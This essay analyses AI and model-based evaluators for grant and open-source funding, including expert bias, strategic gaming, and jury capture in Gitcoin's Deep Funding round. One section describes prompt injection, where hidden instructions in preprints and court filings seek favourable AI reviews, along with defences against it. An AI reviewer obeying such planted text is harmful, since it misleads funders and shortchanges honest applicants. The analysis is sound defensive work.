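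The models also rarely gave low scores. One reviewer thought a study's results could be useful locally but were unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini credited the same study with "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that the models rely on a paper's claims about its own importance, whereas reviewers also know what researchers in their field find interesting.

Language models agree with experts about equally well whether they read the full article or only its title and abstract. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) concludes that the scores are guesses based on patterns, not genuine evaluations. That seems likely, but the evidence is not conclusive, since an abstract may contain most of what a reader needs to rank an article that has already passed peer review. Grant proposals have not been through peer review, so scoring them from the title and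 abstract alone may work less well.

These studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models are available now and may achieve higher correlations than those above.

UK assessors have been slower to change. The 2022 report recommended pilot tests in the next REF, which is planned for 2029. At the time, Wonkhe, a higher-education policy website, expected that panels might at most choose to consult predictions alongside their own judgment, as some already do with citation counts. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) still discusses the use of language models in the REF only as a possibility.

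### Preferences that experts don't share

A model that imperfectly matches experts can have biases of its own. Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 REF articles with how hard the abstracts were to read. In 23 of the 34 fields, articles with more complex abstracts tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT. Experts' scores showed the same pattern in only nine fields, and in six others experts gave lower scores to departments with more complex abstracts.

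Part of this difference may be because the expert scores were departmental averages. The researchers also looked at 3,000 articles in health and the life sciences that had individual scores. In clinical medicine, the correlation between sentence length and score was 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for the individual scores. However, the individual scores were one researcher's estimates of what the REF would have given, not the panels' decisions. The study also doesn't show that complex writing causes higher scores, since difficult abstracts may describe different kinds of research.

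The 2022 models gave more reassuring results. Across fields, they showed no systematic bias for or against women or early-career researchers relative to the panels' scores. But this comparison would not reveal a bias the models had copied from the panels, for example if a panel had underrated women's work.

### When the experts discriminate

The best-known example of a program copying discrimination comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at the school, studied how its staff chose applicants for interview, then wrote a program to do the same. He adjusted it until it agreed closely with the selectors. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a BMJ editorial, put the correlation at 90–95%. By 1982, the program was doing all of the school's initial screening.

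In 1986, two of the school's lecturers took their concerns to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found that the program gave worse scores to women and to people with non-European names. A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, while being a woman worsened it by three on average. As many as 60 people a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or ethnic background.

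Franglen's program copied this discrimination from the selectors, and it matched their decisions closely enough to pass any test of agreement with them. Lowry and Macpherson noted that St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most other London medical schools. Selectors elsewhere may have been as biased, or more so, without leaving such clear evidence.

Consistency makes models of judges more accurate, but it also means they apply any bias more consistently. Suppose two equally good projects compete for one grant, and reviewers tend to mark one down by 0.2 points because it comes from an unfamiliar institution. If each score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalized project still wins about 39% of the time. A model that has learned the penalty but not the randomness will never choose it, even though the average penalty is the same.

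Averaging many experts doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the differences between them but keeps whatever they have in common. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and give it the wrong weight, a model of them will too.

Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021), in *AI-assisted peer review*, trained a model to predict peer reviewers' scores using only the text of 3,300 papers from three conferences. It could partly predict the scores from superficial features such as readability and formatting. This may be because a paper's appearance influences reviewers, or because careless presentation is a sign of careless research. The researchers warn that in the first case, a model trained on reviews will reproduce the reviewers' bias, for example against authors who write differently because of where they come from.

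The REF raises a similar question about research methods. Thelwall and colleagues found that panels in some fields were disproportionately likely to give low scores to articles using qualitative methods, such as interviews, and they thought the models might use this pattern to predict scores. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) calls it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether such scores show bias. The experts may be right that this work is weaker on average. Even so, a good interview study would lose points because of other people's studies, unless the model could recognise what makes it good.

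### Do models penalise new ideas?

Experts seem to undervalue novelty. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned research proposals. Proposals that combined topics in highly unusual ways got lower scores. Random assignment rules out the explanation that novel proposals went to stricter reviewers, although some of those proposals may really have been worse. A model trained on such scores would probably learn the same penalty.

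Models may also add their own penalty against novel work, because they learn which words, journals and track records went with high scores in the past. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a model trained on the 2021 scores would have no information about a virus that appeared later. Predictions also got worse when the researchers applied a model to articles from a different year, and the wider the gap between the years, the worse they got. Their report says some predictions were probably wrong because the models can't judge how significant or innovative a finding is.

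None of this proves that models treat novel work worse than experts do. A model that can't recognise an innovative article may give it an average score, which could be higher or lower than the panel's. The 2022 models didn't systematically disadvantage articles that universities had flagged as interdisciplinary, but those flags were unreliable, and interdisciplinary work isn't necessarily novel. A direct test would measure each article's novelty and check whether the difference between the model's score and the expert's grows as novelty increases. The REF has destroyed the 2021 panels' scores for individual articles, so nobody can now run this test on them.

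In Deep Funding, new projects are at a disadvantage because some contestants' models use a repository's age, stars and number of contributors, all of which favour established software. Jurors may recognise the value of a six-month-old tool that solves an important problem, but a model that relies on those statistics will probably underrate it.

### Is a biased model easier to fix than a biased panel?

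There is a good case for preferring a model to a panel even if it has learned the experts' biases, because those biases are easier to measure in a model. Anyone with access to it can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and see whether the score changes. Testing a panel this way is much harder, since its members will remember the first application and may guess the purpose of the second. At St George's, the penalties were written into the program, so investigators could say how many points applicants lost because of their names, which they could not have done for the selectors' own judgments.

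A fixed model is also easier to correct than a human panel. Removing a penalty from a formula takes minutes and affects every later decision, whereas training a panel may not change how it behaves. This argument is most convincing for simple formulas. A large language model has no single weight for a person's name to delete, although people can still test how it responds to different names.

Removing the information that causes a bias may not be enough, because a model can use other facts that correlate with it. A model that isn't given applicants' names could still learn to penalise them for their place of birth or school. The funder therefore has to check the results for each group, which requires data on who belongs to it and records of past scores. That check can show that a group gets less money, but deciding whether it deserved more requires evidence beyond the experts' judgments.

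Correcting a model's biases also tends to make it agree less with the experts it imitates. The REF instructs its panels to ignore journals' citation rates, yet Thelwall and colleagues found that including journals' names slightly improved predictions in most of their tests. Leaving the names out might be fairer to good articles in obscure journals, but the model would match the panels slightly less well.

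This is a serious problem for a contest that rewards only agreement with its jury. Suppose Deep Funding's jurors give one kind of software twice as much credit as it deserves, relative to everything else. Under the scoring formula from the late-2025 trial, a model that corrected the mistake would have an average error 0.48 higher than one that copied it, on every comparison between that kind of software and another. Keeping some of the jury's answers secret would not help, because the secret answers would contain the same bias. The organisers would have to overrule their own jury, either by correcting the winning model afterwards or by changing the answers that entries are scored against.

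## How applicants game a learned evaluator

Developers train a learned evaluator on applications and software that people produced before the model controlled any money. Once it does control money, applicants have a reason to change whatever it measures, and the patterns it learned may stop holding. For example, a repository's star count is a fair sign of popularity only while nobody gains much by collecting stars. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in 1975, and the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is now called Goodhart's law.

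### Why applicants choose polish over quality

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a rule that scores or sorts them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) assumes that each applicant works on a feature until more effort would cost more than it adds to the score. If costs rise with the square of effort, the best effort is the feature's weight in the score divided by its cost.

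Suppose a funder scores applications as 0.7 times quality plus 0.3 times polish, meaning clear writing and attractive presentation. Raising quality by *e* takes 5*e*² units of work, and raising polish by *e* takes 0.5*e*², a tenth as much. The work needed for a little more of each is then 10*e* per unit of quality and *e* per unit of polish. The applicant stops when these reach 0.7 and 0.3, the amounts that a unit of each adds to the score, so quality rises by 0.07 and polish by 0.30. Polish rises about 4.3 times as much as quality and accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise in the score, although quality has more than twice the weight.

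To make the applicant put equal effort into both, the funder would have to set the weights at about 0.91 and 0.09. Ordinary training won't produce those weights, because it weights each feature only by how well it predicted the experts' past judgments, not by how easily applicants can change it.

If polishing were equally hard for all applicants, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, points out that such a rule still predicts well, but people waste effort gaming it. The ranking gets worse when some applicants are better at gaming than others. Someone who finds polishing half as hard as usual does 0.6 units of it instead of 0.3 and gains an extra 0.09 points, enough to beat a rival whose work is up to 0.13 higher in quality.

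AI writing tools could make this much worse. If they cut the effort needed for polish by another factor of ten and leave the effort needed for quality unchanged, the ratio rises from 4.3 to 43. In practice, an application can only be so polished, and once nearly all of them reach that point, polish no longer separates good applicants from bad ones. AI also helps people do research and write useful software. If it reduced the effort needed for polish and quality by the same proportion, the ratio would stay at 4.3.

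Before AI, good writing was evidence of an applicant's ability because it took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers' written proposals indicated their ability until language models disrupted the signal. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), employers now give more weight to a worker's past jobs on the platform, which are harder to fake. But a learned evaluator trained on data from before AI writing became widely available will keep rewarding good prose until someone retrains it.

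AI also makes it easier to apply, because proposals take less work to write. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, about 60% more than the year before, for 373 planned awards. *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026) names AI as one possible cause but notes that the council had also widened eligibility. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, a report on a September 2026 workshop, found 20 organisations using or considering ways to control demand, such as caps on applications and early screening. Some are also exploring lotteries and AI-assisted screening. A lottery among all adequate applications would discourage gaming, since extra polish gains nothing once an application is good enough to enter, but an AI screen would encourage it by giving every applicant a reason to write for the model.

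### Copying winners, padding code and splitting projects

Applicants who don't know the scoring rule can still imitate the applications that won. In Times Higher Education's *Funders mull robot reviewers for Research Excellence Framework* (2022), Mike Thelwall, who worked on the REF experiment, said that more authors will probably mention randomised controlled trials in their abstracts if doing so predicts a high score.

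Grant proposals already seem to be growing more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026) examines proposals from two large American universities. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, even among proposals from the same researcher. At the National Science Foundation, there was no significant difference. Oleksandr Kovalenko's Ukrainian article *AI Helps Prepare Grant Applications but Narrows the Diversity of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that the proposals with more AI-generated text were closer in meaning to projects that had already won funding.

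Applicants may not have been trying to imitate past winners, since language models may steer anyone towards familiar ideas. The evidence doesn't show how a learned evaluator would have scored the proposals, but one trained on past awards would probably favour proposals that resemble them.

There is more direct evidence that rewording works on AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) superficially rephrased the abstracts of papers that an AI review had recommended rejecting, and the manipulation succeeded more than half the time.

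In software, the equivalent of polish is code that looks impressive but does nothing useful. An AI agent can easily add features nobody needs, tests that check very little, and a steady stream of small updates. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists 50 tasks that used to take enough effort to limit how many people attempted them, including writing grant proposals and proposing changes to open-source projects.

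GG24 would be easy to game in this way. Its eligibility rules required a change to the code within the previous three months, which a trivial edit would satisfy. Some contestants' models use a repository's size and number of contributors, though its age is much harder to fake. Nobody appears to have documented a Deep Funding project padding its code, but the round hasn't paid out yet, so projects have had little to gain. The closest evidence comes from the reviewing of research papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment, BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers without doing any real experiments and AI reviewers still assessed some of them favourably.

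Applicants can get more funding by splitting one project into several when the evaluator understates the differences between projects. Suppose a project deserves four times as much as an ordinary project but gets only twice as much. If its developers divide it into four equal parts, each part gets as much as an ordinary project, so together they receive twice what the whole project did. Splitting gains nothing if the evaluator gets the ratios right, and it reduces the total if the evaluator exaggerates them.

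This supports one of the GG24 organisers' reasons for keeping the multiplier. But judging repositories separately can penalise honest projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives the example of Grow the Pie, whose code was in three repositories, none good enough to qualify by itself. Grouping related repositories before scoring them would help with both problems, although someone would have to decide which ones belong together.

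The organisers are also considering a refundable bond for projects that want to enter. A project that the market valued too low could lose its bond, so developers who split a project would risk a bond on each piece. But honest developers of small new projects would face the same risk.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A language model that reads an application may follow instructions it finds there, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Applicants can hide the instructions where software will read them but people are unlikely to notice. The attack doesn't work on a formula that uses only numbers, such as counts of stars and contributors, though applicants can still inflate those numbers.

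In July 2025, an audit found 18 research preprints (papers posted before peer review) with hidden instructions asking for a favourable AI review. That number is small, but it leaves out any attempts that went undetected. Controlled studies cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* show that such instructions can raise AI reviewers' ratings and reduce the number of weaknesses they report.

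The practice has since spread beyond research. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a case of prompt injection in which a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings and, after being caught, hid more. Lawyers who tested the method found that some AI models flagged the instructions, while others did not.

Institutions have begun to treat hidden prompts as misconduct. South Korean guidelines now ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from a biomechanics journal because its hidden instructions breached editorial policy, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in papers, found a similar instruction in a preprint with a simple text search, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give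 this paper a good review’* (2026). The journal's version of that paper no longer contained the instruction, so anyone checking only published papers would have missed it.

Applicants will have more reason to game AI reviewers as AI reviews become more influential. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also report that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

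Buterin made the same point about funding in September 2025, in response to a demonstration in which a malicious calendar invitation caused ChatGPT to leak private emails. If an AI allocates money, he wrote, people will put instructions to pay them "in as many places as they can". CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that he again preferred a market of models, this time with spot checks that anyone can trigger and a human jury evaluates. In Richardson's *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance’* (2025), Buterin argues that outside models provide diversity, and that their builders and other traders have an incentive to watch for and correct problems.

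The warning seems right, but a market of models only partly solves the problem. Several GG24 contestants asked language models to rate the same repositories, so one hidden instruction could affect many entries. It could also reach the jury through Verdict's AI-written summaries. Buterin expects language models to help the jurors who carry out spot checks as well, and a manipulated summary could keep those jurors from detecting the manipulation.

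Funders can easily block most hidden text by giving the model only what a person would see on the page. They should apply the same filter to any tool that writes summaries for jurors. The filter won't catch visible false claims or prose tuned to raise a model's score.

### A field experiment with published scoring rules

The best measurement of how people respond when they know how a model scores them comes from Kenya. To imitate apps that base lending decisions on phone use, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about each person's phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. They also surveyed the participants to measure the characteristics they wanted to predict, including income and performance on an intelligence test.

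In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as each incoming call. These payments showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour about twice as easily as those at the 10th.

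In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they belonged to some group, such as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule or one that anticipated gaming, and randomly chose who could see their rule. Those who could see it got the formula in plain words and a calculator. An example in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* starts at 200 shillings, adds 5 for every ten calls made and deducts 1 for every ten texts sent, with a further deduction for evening texts.

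People who knew only the goal were bad at gaming. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% among people who saw the formula. In the income challenge, participants who knew only the goal appeared to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could be due to chance.

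To build the rule that accounted for gaming, the researchers looked for weights that would predict well after people had responded to them. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Dividing that weight by the estimated cost of changing the behaviour, 0.035, gives a predicted drop of about 11 texts a week for a typical person. The new rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted drop to about three. The weight on outgoing calls, which cost nearly 14 times as much to manipulate, barely changed.

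The table shows the typical payment error across all the challenges, measured against what each person would have received if the researchers had known their true characteristics.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula made its payments 23% less accurate. When people could see the formula, using one designed to account for gaming reduced the error by 11%, from $4.64 to $4.13. That formula was also slightly more accurate when hidden, but the difference may be due to chance. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two formulas when shown may also be due to chance.

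### How much does openness cost?

If a funder replaced a secret standard rule with a published one that anticipates gaming, its typical error would rise from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%. That increase seems acceptable if it lets applicants know how the funder will judge them. Keeping the standard rule secret may not even avoid the extra error, because people can work it out. In one case the researchers cite, someone used 30 SIM cards to learn how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day.

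The loss from gaming could be larger or smaller for grants. The Kenyan participants had a week to respond and could earn at most about $10, whereas one percentage point of GG24's pool is worth $3,500, and its projects have months to prepare. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income and intelligence test results, so the rules were inaccurate before anyone gamed them. Gaming might reduce the accuracy of a better rule by more. On the other hand, an applicant who knows what a funder values may do better work, whereas the Kenyan participants couldn't raise their incomes by sending fewer texts.

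Deep Funding can't rely much on secrecy because its contestants describe their models on a public forum and Buterin's principle of credible neutrality requires published rules. A funder with a private model has more choice about what to disclose. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues that openness about prompts and procedures should let people contest a decision without making manipulation unnecessarily easy. For example, the funder could publish the criteria in advance and the exact weights and prompts after the payments are final. Applicants could then check how the funder treated them, but the next round's applicants would also learn the rule unless the funder changed it.

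A funder could also try to discourage gaming by choosing its weights at random from several reasonable sets. Björkegren and colleagues point out that this uncertainty discourages gaming only if people dislike risk, and that it undermines one purpose of openness, which is to let people know how the funder will evaluate them.

To account for gaming in a rule, a funder has to know how easily applicants can change each feature. Few funders can run a 1,557-person experiment to measure this, but they could ask people who know the field. The researchers tried this with 171 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers. Their guesses about how hard each feature was to change had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, using the guesses considerably improved the simulated income rule and made the intelligence rule only negligibly worse. Deep Funding's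 organisers could ask maintainers how hard it would be to fake stars, contributors or frequent updates, then give less weight to the easiest.

Dropping features that are easy to fake is less effective, because they may still contain useful information. In the Kenya simulations, leaving them out sometimes made predictions worse.

### Challenges, audits, retraining and varied models

Buterin's spot checks would let people who notice something suspicious force a jury to look at it. To discourage frivolous challenges, a funder could ask for a deposit *D*, which the challenger loses if the jury upholds the model's score, and pay a reward *R* if the jury overturns it. If investigating costs *K*, a challenge is worth making when the chance of winning exceeds

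(*D* + *K*) / (*R* + *D*)

With a $200 deposit, a $100 investigation and a $1,000 reward, a challenger needs a better than 25% chance of winning to expect a profit. The funder also has to pay for the jury's time, and should ask several jurors about each case. Jurors often disagree, so with only one, an honest challenger could easily lose by bad luck and a frivolous one could win.

Most small overpayments would probably go unchallenged. The GG24 organisers expect to divide the money among about 3,000 repositories, nearly all of them dependencies. If the main projects keep about 77% of their funding, as the jury's published originality scores suggest, the average dependency will receive roughly $28. It wouldn't be worth spending $100 to find out whether it should have received $14. But a developer who doubled the payments to 100 such packages could gain $1,400, so a single challenge should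 be able to cover all the packages connected to the same person.

Random audits are better at finding small or unobtrusive gaming because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The number a funder needs depends on the penalty. Suppose an honest project would receive $8,000 and gaming raises that to $10,000. If a caught project loses everything, gaming stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches 20%. If auditors recognise gaming only half the time, they would have to check 40% of projects. If caught projects were also excluded from the next round, where they could expect another $8,000, the necessary chance of being caught would fall to about 11%. An audit that only corrects the score is a weak deterrent, because a project could still gain $2,000 by gaming and would risk only the effort it spent.

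Auditing 20% of GG24's roughly 3,000 repositories would mean about 600 checks. With one expert spending ten minutes on each check at $100 an hour, this would cost $10,000, and a serious investigation would take much longer. Audits would catch hidden instructions and useless code if the experts looked at the original files, but they would often miss polished writing because good prose may impress experts too. Experts also can't fairly punish an applicant for editing an application well.

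Retraining the model on recent cases lets it adjust to the features people have learned to fake, but only after some of those people have received money. Repeated retraining can also fail to produce stable weights. In one simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show this danger, the weight on the most easily manipulated feature kept switching between high and low, because people stopped faking the feature when its weight fell, which made it look informative again. In simulations with the Kenya data, retraining came close to the rule that anticipated gaming after about four rounds, then got worse. A funder with one round a year would need about four years to get that far.

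Each retraining also needs new expert judgments, which these funders lack. If the experts have started to favor polished applications, the retrained model will too.

Using several different models is the cheapest defence against hidden instructions. Suppose five models would each give an application 60 points, but a hidden instruction makes one give it 100. The average rises to 68, but the median stays at 60. Unusually large disagreement between the models is also a good reason to send the application to a person. The main expense is running and maintaining the models, or paying prizes and trading subsidies if outsiders supply them, as in Deep Funding.

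Taking the median of five models' scores defends against gaming only if the models have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues' rephrased abstracts were effective even when written without knowledge of the reviewing model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also cites evidence that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. If all five models give higher scores to the same kind of writing, an applicant who writes that way will raise the median.

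## Who controls the experts, the rules and the model

Applicants can also get more money from a learned evaluator by influencing the people who choose its experts, write its rules and pick its model. Economists have studied a similar problem in government since 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. Stigler borrowed from Mancur Olson the idea that a small, well-informed group can organise more easily than a large, scattered one (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule costs each of a million customers $1 and gives each of ten firms $100,000, the firms will lobby hard for it and hardly any customers will make the effort to oppose it.

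People now associate the idea of regulatory capture with Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, looked more closely at regulators, who often know things about an industry that the politicians overseeing them do not. In the working-paper version, they reject the idea that the group willing to pay most simply wins. They show that one response to the danger of capture is to reduce how much each group can gain from a decision.

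Grant funding has a similar imbalance. A few dozen projects can each gain thousands of dollars, while each donor or user loses little when money goes to the wrong project. Capture can also happen without lobbying. Another ProMarket article disputes Stigler's rule and argues that regulators' beliefs about what will do good nearly always matter, so we should ask whose information they trust. For Deep Funding, influence through trusted information seems a more realistic danger than lobbying, because most people who know enough to judge developer tools also build them.

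### Six decisions that shape the payments

Moss and Carpenter stress in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind. Examining each decision in a funding round is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole round is captured. A learned evaluator depends on at least six such decisions.

| Decision | Who made it in GG24 |
|---|---|
| What to ask the experts | The organisers |
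| Whose judgments to collect | Anyone with an Ethereum name could volunteer, but most answers came from people an organiser had contacted |
| Which judgments count | A three-person committee |
| Which projects are eligible | An earlier contest's winning model, then the round operators |
| What sets the weights | The organisers chose a prediction market |
| When people may override the result | An evaluator or the round operator |

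The organisers disclosed these arrangements and asked for better designs, and there is no sign of misuse. But the decisions differ a lot in how much money they can move and how easily outsiders can check them.

The wording of the question affects which projects get funded, even when every juror is honest. Gitcoin's rules define a project's value to Ethereum as "past, present and future". A juror who thinks mainly about the past will favour tools that a generation of developers learned from, while one who thinks about the next five years will favour newer tools. If the organisers asked only about future value, money would move from old projects to new ones without any juror changing their mind.

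The committee that accepts or rejects judgments has more direct power. Its members are Devansh Mehta, who is also a round operator, and two people from the Dev Tools Guild, a group that had projects in the trial. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the committee keeps only comparisons with strong written reasons. It can add members by a two-thirds vote.

Suppose ten jurors compare projects A and B. Six say that A deserves three times as much money as B, and four say the reverse. Averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale gives A 1.25 times as much as B. If the committee rejects two of the four answers that favour B because the reasons are weak, the ratio rises to 1.73. If the two projects were splitting $100,000, A's share would rise from about $55,000 to $63,000.

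When anyone can volunteer as a juror, some filter is necessary to reject careless answers and stop a project from enrolling ten friends. But a filter based on written reasons favours people who write well, and a language model can supply strong-sounding reasons for any answer. The organisers call the committee a stopgap and say it "holds significant power". They plan to track the percentage of judgments it accepts, but that figure won't show whether its rejections favoured anyone. Publishing the rejected judgments with the committee's reasons, and calculating the weights with and without those judgments, would be more informative.

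### Who gets into the round

Eligibility decisions can affect even more money, because an excluded project gets nothing. GG24's organisers carried over 44 projects from the trial without further checks, all from three established groups: the Dev Tools Guild, Protocol Guild and the Argot Collective. The 201 new candidates were screened by a model that had won the trial by matching jurors' judgments about those groups' projects. If the jurors shared a blind spot, the model may have excluded the projects that would have revealed it.

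The organisers could check for false rejections by sending jurors a random 12 of the 121 candidates that the model screened out. If a fifth of the rejections were wrong, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them.

People then removed 27 of the model's 80 choices. They had less discretion than it may seem, because anyone can check when a project's code last changed and whether the project describes itself as an app. The cut-off of 80 is harder to assess because the organisers didn't explain it in their update.

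The operators also added Deep Funding's own repository, which would receive about $3,600 if it got an average share of the pool. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* cut the repository's weight by 10%, calling it "meta/contest tooling, not Ethereum infrastructure." The sum is small, but jurors have to judge a project run by the people who recruited them. A fixed fee announced in advance would pay for the same work without this conflict.

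### Choosing between results and overriding them

Organisers gain another kind of power when they can see several possible allocations before choosing one. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* proposes running a vote, a model contest and a market side by side, then letting decision makers choose the resulting allocation they prefer. It acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to stop operators picking the allocation that most favours their associates.

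Even if all three lists were unbiased, an operator who chose among them could favour a project. Suppose the lists give a project 2% on average, with independent random errors of about half a percentage point. An operator who always picks the list with the highest share for that project would get it about 2.4% on average, or about $1,500 extra from a $350,000 pool. The organisers could prevent this by announcing in advance that they will base payments on the list closest to the held-out judgments.

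The retrospective also suggests using the models' predictions to expose a committee's favouritism. This could work when the models were trained on someone else's decisions, but it would work badly in Deep Funding, where the models are meant to match judgments that the committee approved.

Gitcoin's rules for GG24 are unclear about who may override the market. One passage names an evaluator, while another names the round operator and gives the example of models that assign zero to every project except one. The rules also set no threshold for how much price volatility or evidence of manipulation justifies an override.

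Removing the override would leave the round exposed to anyone who could afford to push up a price. A narrower rule could keep the protection with less discretion. For example, if a project's price changed by more than half in the final week, five randomly chosen jurors could set its weight, and the organisers would have to publish the jurors' answers.

### Should every project have to supply a juror?

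Niemerg proposes paying a project only after someone connected with it has answered the jury's questions, which would bring in both knowledge and self-interest. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he argues that it is fair to ask projects to contribute to a mechanism that benefits them, and that the people closest to a project know it best.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Danielle Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

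Good researchers get more citations, so a simple comparison would not separate favouritism from quality. Li therefore compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications. Researchers often apply with nearly finished work and publish it even without the grant, so Li could also measure the quality of rejected applications. She matched applications to these publications and counted their citations.

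Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. Reviewers favoured work close to their own regardless of its quality, but they were also better at judging it. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) reports that a related permanent member made the committee over 50% more sensitive to an application's quality. Li estimated that treating these applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of funded research by 2–3%. The version published in 2017, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

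Citations don't measure every harm from bias. Li told Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she says that students from outside a clubby field may never enter it.

In Li's theoretical model, whether a funder should follow a biased reviewer's advice depends on the size of the bias. The reviewer recommends a related application whenever its expected quality is higher than *U* − *B*, where *U* is the value of the funder's next-best use of the money and *B* is the reviewer's private benefit. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and *U* is 6. A reviewer with a *B* of 1 recommends everything above 5. Those applications average 7.5, which is more than *U*, so the funder should follow the advice. A reviewer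 with a *B* of 5 recommends everything above 1. Those applications average only 5.5, which is less than *U*, so the funder should ignore the advice.

The NIH reviewers in Li's study shared a field with the applicants but would not receive the grant themselves. A maintainer who judges their own project may receive the money, so their *B* is probably much larger. A statistical fit also uses their answer without adjusting for bias, whereas a committee can discount advice it knows to be biased. Li's results therefore support using jurors who work on similar software, but not letting them judge their own projects.

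### What rival jurors would do

Jurors may also mark down their competitors. In grant rounds at JOGL, an open-science community, 65% of reviewers were applicants with competing projects. *Community review* reports that these applicants gave significantly lower scores than other reviewers. They also knew less about the projects they scored, and scores rose slightly with expertise, so rivalry may not explain the whole difference.

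Pairwise comparisons remove some of this bias, because a juror who marks down every rival equally doesn't change the ratio between any two of them. Marking down one rival also earns very little in a large pool. Suppose a juror's project has 1% of GG24's pool and the juror cuts a rival from 10% to 8%. The other projects share the difference in proportion to their weights, so the juror's project gains about $80. Raising the project's own weight from 1% to 1.2% would earn it $700.

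If every maintainer overrated their own project, many of the exaggerations would cancel out. When project A's maintainer says A deserves five times as much as project B, and B's maintainer says the reverse, the fitted model rates the two equally. The money would then be spread evenly, which the organisers wanted to avoid, and maintainers who answered honestly would lose out.

Under Niemerg's proposal, projects would presumably also choose who represents them, which could favor biased representatives. Biased judges are more likely to be selected for the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations choose the judges, but less likely in ski jumping, where central officials choose them.

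The proposal would be safer if each question went to people who know the answer but don't profit from it. Maintainers could compare other projects, but not their own or its closest competitors. People other than a project's maintainers should judge its originality, because raising that score from 0.7 to 0.8 is worth about $360 to an average GG24 project. Maintainers are better placed to divide money among their dependencies, because the split doesn't change what their own project keeps. They should still disclose any package they or their colleagues maintain.

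### Does a model make bribery less rewarding?

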